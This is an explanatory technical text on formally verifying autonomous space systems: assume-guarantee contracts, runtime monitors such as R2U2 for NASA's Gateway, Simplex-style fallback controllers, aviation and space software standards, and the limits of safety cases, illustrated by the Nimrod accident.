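The camera software guarantees exactly what the planner assumes. The rover's centre therefore stays at least 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 metre from every rock, which leaves 0.2 metres to spare.

However, no component guarantees that the ground slopes by at most 15 degrees. If the rover slides half a metre sideways on a steeper slope, it can hit a rock. Every component has still met its contract, because the driving software's contract does not cover steeper ground.

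One remedy is for the planner to guarantee gentle slopes within 0.2 metres of the route, which requires the camera software to map slopes as well. The argument is then circular, because staying near the route relies on gentle ground, which the planner guarantees only near the route. It is still sound because the rover starts on the route, and gentle ground at each moment keeps it near the route at the next. A circular argument can fail if its steps are not ordered in time. For example, suppose one contract requires the heater to be off whenever the radio is off at the same moment, and another requires the radio to be off whenever the heater is off. Both can be on together without breaking either contract, so the contracts do not guarantee that either is off.

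HAMR, a tool for developing embedded systems, checks, once for each connection, that the sender's guarantee implies the receiver's assumption. Its proof about the whole system assumes that each component meets its contract, so engineers have to verify each component separately.

Contracts can also guide design. Pacti, a tool for contracts written as linear inequalities, can calculate what a missing component must guarantee. If the rover had no driving software yet, Pacti would show that the software must keep the rover within 0.4 metres of the route. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to the design of spacecraft for a rendezvous.

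A contract can contain a mistake. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that assumes all the planner's routes contain the goal and guarantees to choose one shorter than all the others. If the planner returns no routes, the assumption is trivially true, but the agent has nothing to choose. If two routes tie for shortest, no choice satisfies the guarantee.

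Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, use contracts to verify robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. Engineers choose a method for each node, perhaps testing for a learned component and proof for a planner. The contract and the method are not always formally linked, so someone has to judge whether the tests are good enough to support the contract's guarantee. As a safeguard, a tool also turns the contracts into monitors.

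### A simulated Curiosity rover

People on Earth make most of the real Curiosity rover's decisions. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, put an agent in charge of a simulated one. It patrols a set of waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. They used a different method for each part of the software:

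| Part | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF, which explores the agent program itself | After setting off for waypoint A, the rover eventually believes it is there |
| Interface between the agent and its surroundings | Proof in Dafny | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Action library, which passes commands to the hardware | Model checking in CSP | Every command to the arm eventually produces a result |
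| Assumptions about the surroundings | Runtime monitor | If wind and radiation are both below 5, the software classes conditions as "fine" |

Cardoso and colleagues write that all three formal models guided their choice of monitors. The one they print comes from the Dafny model.

The properties do not yet form a proof about the whole rover. AJPF's formula requires the agent to believe it has arrived, but the CSP property guarantees only that a command produces some result, which could be a report of failure. The rule about "fine" conditions is also too weak on its own, because software that called a storm "fine" would satisfy it. The researchers left the task of linking the results for future work. A year later, *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) still reported a lack of methods for doing so.

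### Generating a monitor from a formula

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when a formal requirement is broken. Suppose the rover must stop within two ticks of its clock whenever the ground is too steep:

```
G (steep → F[0,2] stopped)
```

A monitor generator works out what the formula still requires after each possible observation. If the rover is moving on steep ground, it must stop within the next two ticks. If it is still moving one tick later, it has one tick left. Each different remaining requirement becomes a state of the monitor:

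| Current state | Next state if moving on gentle ground | Next state if moving on steep ground | Next state if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing due | Nothing due | Two ticks left | Nothing due |
| Two ticks left | One tick left | One tick left | Nothing due |
| One tick left | Broken | Broken | Nothing due |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The monitor looks up one entry per tick, so it needs very little computing power. It avoids state explosion because it follows only the run that actually occurs.

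Monitors cannot settle some properties while the system is running. This monitor can report that the rover has broken the rule, but never that the rule will always hold, because the rover might break it on the next slope. For `F radio`, a monitor can confirm success but never failure, and for `G (waiting → F radio)` it can never give a final verdict either way. Monitors therefore often give provisional verdicts, such as "satisfied so far". These can become final when the system shuts down, but by then it is too late to act on them.

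Monitors can be useful even on a formally verified robot. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, had a fault that made its joint-sensor readings look like those from a high twisting force. Its control system froze and waited for instructions from Houston. Cardoso and colleagues describe how researchers put monitors on similar hardware, and the monitors could distinguish the fault from an actual high force in real time.

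### Handing control to a simpler program

A monitor can also trigger a response that brings the system to a safe state. Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024), in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, trace this idea partly to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over when necessary. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident.

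Suppose a spacecraft approaches a station at 0.1 metres per second and can brake at 0.001 metres per second squared. A neural network controls its thrusters, and a monitor checks the distance and speed every 10 seconds. In the worst case, the network accelerates towards the station at 0.001 metres per second squared until the next check. By then the craft has covered 1.05 metres and reached 0.11 metres per second, so it needs another 6.05 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore hand control to the braking program if the station is less than 7.1 metres away.

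The network can still bring the craft closer by slowing it down. At 0.01 metres per second, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.35 metres.

The proof holds for any thrust the network commands within the hardware's limits, so engineers need not prove anything about the network itself. They must still show that the distance and speed readings are accurate enough, and that the braking program can run even if the network's computer fails. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* proposes using components' contracts as the checks in such a monitor.

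This arrangement requires a safe state that the simple controller can reach. A rover can usually reach one by stopping, but a lander can't stop halfway through its descent. The simple controller may take over so often that the mission never finishes, so engineers also need a liveness requirement.

### Grasping space debris

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for an almost finished system in which a robotic arm grips the nozzle of a spent rocket motor. They used Dafny to check the choice of grasping point and runtime monitors to check eight of the requirements, including one on the gripper's force.

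Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact. This held because nobody had set the target moving, but in orbit the spacecraft would need a way to check whether it was moving.

The Dafny proof also depends on how closely the model matches the Python program. To prove that filtering never removes every point from the camera's three-dimensional image, the researchers made the model return the unfiltered image whenever filtering would leave no points. The result applies to the Python program only if that program does the same.

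The monitored requirements held in simulation, but two failed on the physical test rig:

| Original requirement | What happened on the rig | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | This was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 newtons |
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |

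The researchers based the new ranges on experiments and similar cases. This is reasonable for a prototype, but before a mission someone would have to show that 100 newtons is enough to hold a real piece of debris.

Simulation can still be useful despite these failures. Luckcuck cites a study in which a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test.

To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues injected one fault, reducing the grip to 40 newtons. The motor slipped from the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation. The monitors ran on log files afterwards, so they could not have prevented the loss. The experiment is also too small to show how many other kinds of fault the monitors would catch.

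### Gateway's contracts and monitors

NASA planned Gateway as a space station orbiting the Moon, with no crew for long periods. According to *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, the final version of the station's Vehicle System Manager was to run it for up to 21 days without ground support, even after faults.

Several companies and countries were building Gateway's modules, so the software team could not test against the finished modules until late. In *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger describe how the team used contracts that stated what each module had to guarantee. The team checked its software against these guarantees, and each module's builders had to verify that their module met them. The team also modelled important parts of the software in TLA+, a specification language, and used a model checker to look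 for problems such as deadlocks.

For checks during operation, NASA chose a monitor called R2U2. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, give the example of a contract requiring that whenever a shared resource is active, exactly one task is using it:

| Time | Resource active | Active tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | A | true |
| 1 | yes | B | true |
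| 2 | no | none | inactive |
| 3 | yes | A and B | false |

The verdict "inactive" means that the contract's assumption does not hold, so engineers can distinguish a contract the software kept from one that held only vacuously. R2U2's temporal logic also puts a time limit on every operator, so the monitor can always reach a final verdict once enough time has passed.

The monitor needs verification too. Kempa and colleagues ran 66 tests of its individual functions, which covered 98.1 per cent of its executable lines. They also compared its output with that of a slower, simpler program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs.

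Gateway's operators would have sent it timelines, which are long sequences of tasks with branches and parallel activities. Model checking could in principle cover every way a timeline might unfold, but it was prone to state explosion, so Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) chose random simulation. Each trial uses random start times, durations and failures, and R2U2 checks the resulting events against the contracts. Engineers can add rare cases, but the trials still cover only a sample of the possible outcomes, so they cannot prove that a timeline will always meet its contracts.

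NASA paused Gateway indefinitely in March 2026 to concentrate on a base on the Moon, according to The Planetary Society's *Ignition* (2026). In April it stopped work on the HALO living module, which had widespread corrosion. NASA's inspector general estimated that Gateway would not have operated until at least 2032, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026). In August, NASA announced that it would turn HALO into three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. These missions will test autonomy, among other technologies, so NASA may reuse some of the software. But Gateway's combination of contracts and monitors has never controlled a station in space.

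### What aviation and space authorities accept

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, ranks software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Under its 2011 formal methods supplement, DO-333, a proof can replace some reviews and tests if the notation has a precise meaning, the method never proves a false property, and the applicant justifies every assumption. Airbus had already used proofs instead of some unit tests on the A380.

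Under DO-333, the applicant still has to test the software on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the processor. If a proof tool's result replaces another check, the applicant may also have to qualify the tool by providing evidence that it works.

NASA's own software rules, NPR 7150.2, emphasize testing more. For safety-critical code, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a rover may drive only when the slope is gentle and its arm is stowed, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. To substitute a proof, a project needs approval for an exception. NASA's *Preparing and Evaluating Commercial Services Contracts* instructs staff to include both DO-178 and NPR 7150 among the standards suppliers must meet.

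European space projects use ECSS-E-ST-40 for software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 for software product assurance. ECSS-Q-ST-80 requires suppliers to justify how they make critical software dependable. A supplier can use formal proof as evidence but does not have to, because the standard also lists other measures, such as defensive programming and full code inspection.

Regulators have also begun to accept the idea of a simple controller that takes over from a complex one. The ASTM F3269 standard describes how to use this arrangement to keep aircraft with complex functions within safe limits.

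Machine learning fits these standards poorly. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for an individual weight in a neural network. SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE have been writing a separate standard, ARP6983/ED-324. They opened a draft for comments in August 2025 and were then aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

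Even if the main document appeared on time, the guidance is incomplete in late 2026 because EUROCAE's target for several supporting documents is June 2027. One of these examines the standard's gaps on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that researchers used to train InnoCube's attitude controller. Regulators also have to recognise a standard before applicants can rely on it for approval.

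### Safety cases and false confidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For the rover among the rocks, it might look like this:

```
Claim: the rover never touches a rock
  Argument: every component keeps its contract, and the contracts fit together
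    Claim: the map shows every rock to within 0.3 m
      Evidence: tests on pictures from Mars
    Claim: the route stays at least 1.2 m from every rock
      Evidence: a proof about the planner
    Claim: the rover stays within 0.2 m of the route on gentle slopes
      Evidence: driving trials
    Claim: the rover never drives on steeper slopes
      Evidence: none yet
```

In an assurance case, a reviewer can see at once which claim has no support. Engineers often draw these cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Farrell and colleagues' 2026 workshop report describes the notation's use for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II* describes an assurance case that NASA's independent verification teams designed to bring together their findings on the systems of a crewed lunar mission.

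One objection to safety cases is that they can make people more confident without making the system safer. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She recommends looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe. If nobody had thought of steep ground, the rover's safety case would lack its last claim but still look complete.

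A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

A score for verification coverage can add to false confidence. In 2019, Farrell and colleagues proposed a measure that counts how many of three kinds of verification can be applied to each of a rover's four components. The total was 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. This score does not measure how strong the evidence is or how likely the rover is to be safe. Testing was the only method for the camera software, and if that software misses a rock, the extra methods applied to the planner do not help.

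The Nimrod review is strong evidence against writing a safety case to justify a decision already made. It is weaker evidence against the safety-case format, since a checklist can also omit a hazard. It is better to have independent reviewers try to refute each claim and record the doubts they cannot resolve. Monitors can keep checking the claims after launch. If the rover's tilt sensor reads 20 degrees on ground that the planner marked as gentle, either the sensor or the slope map is wrong, and engineers should reconsider every claim that depends on either one.
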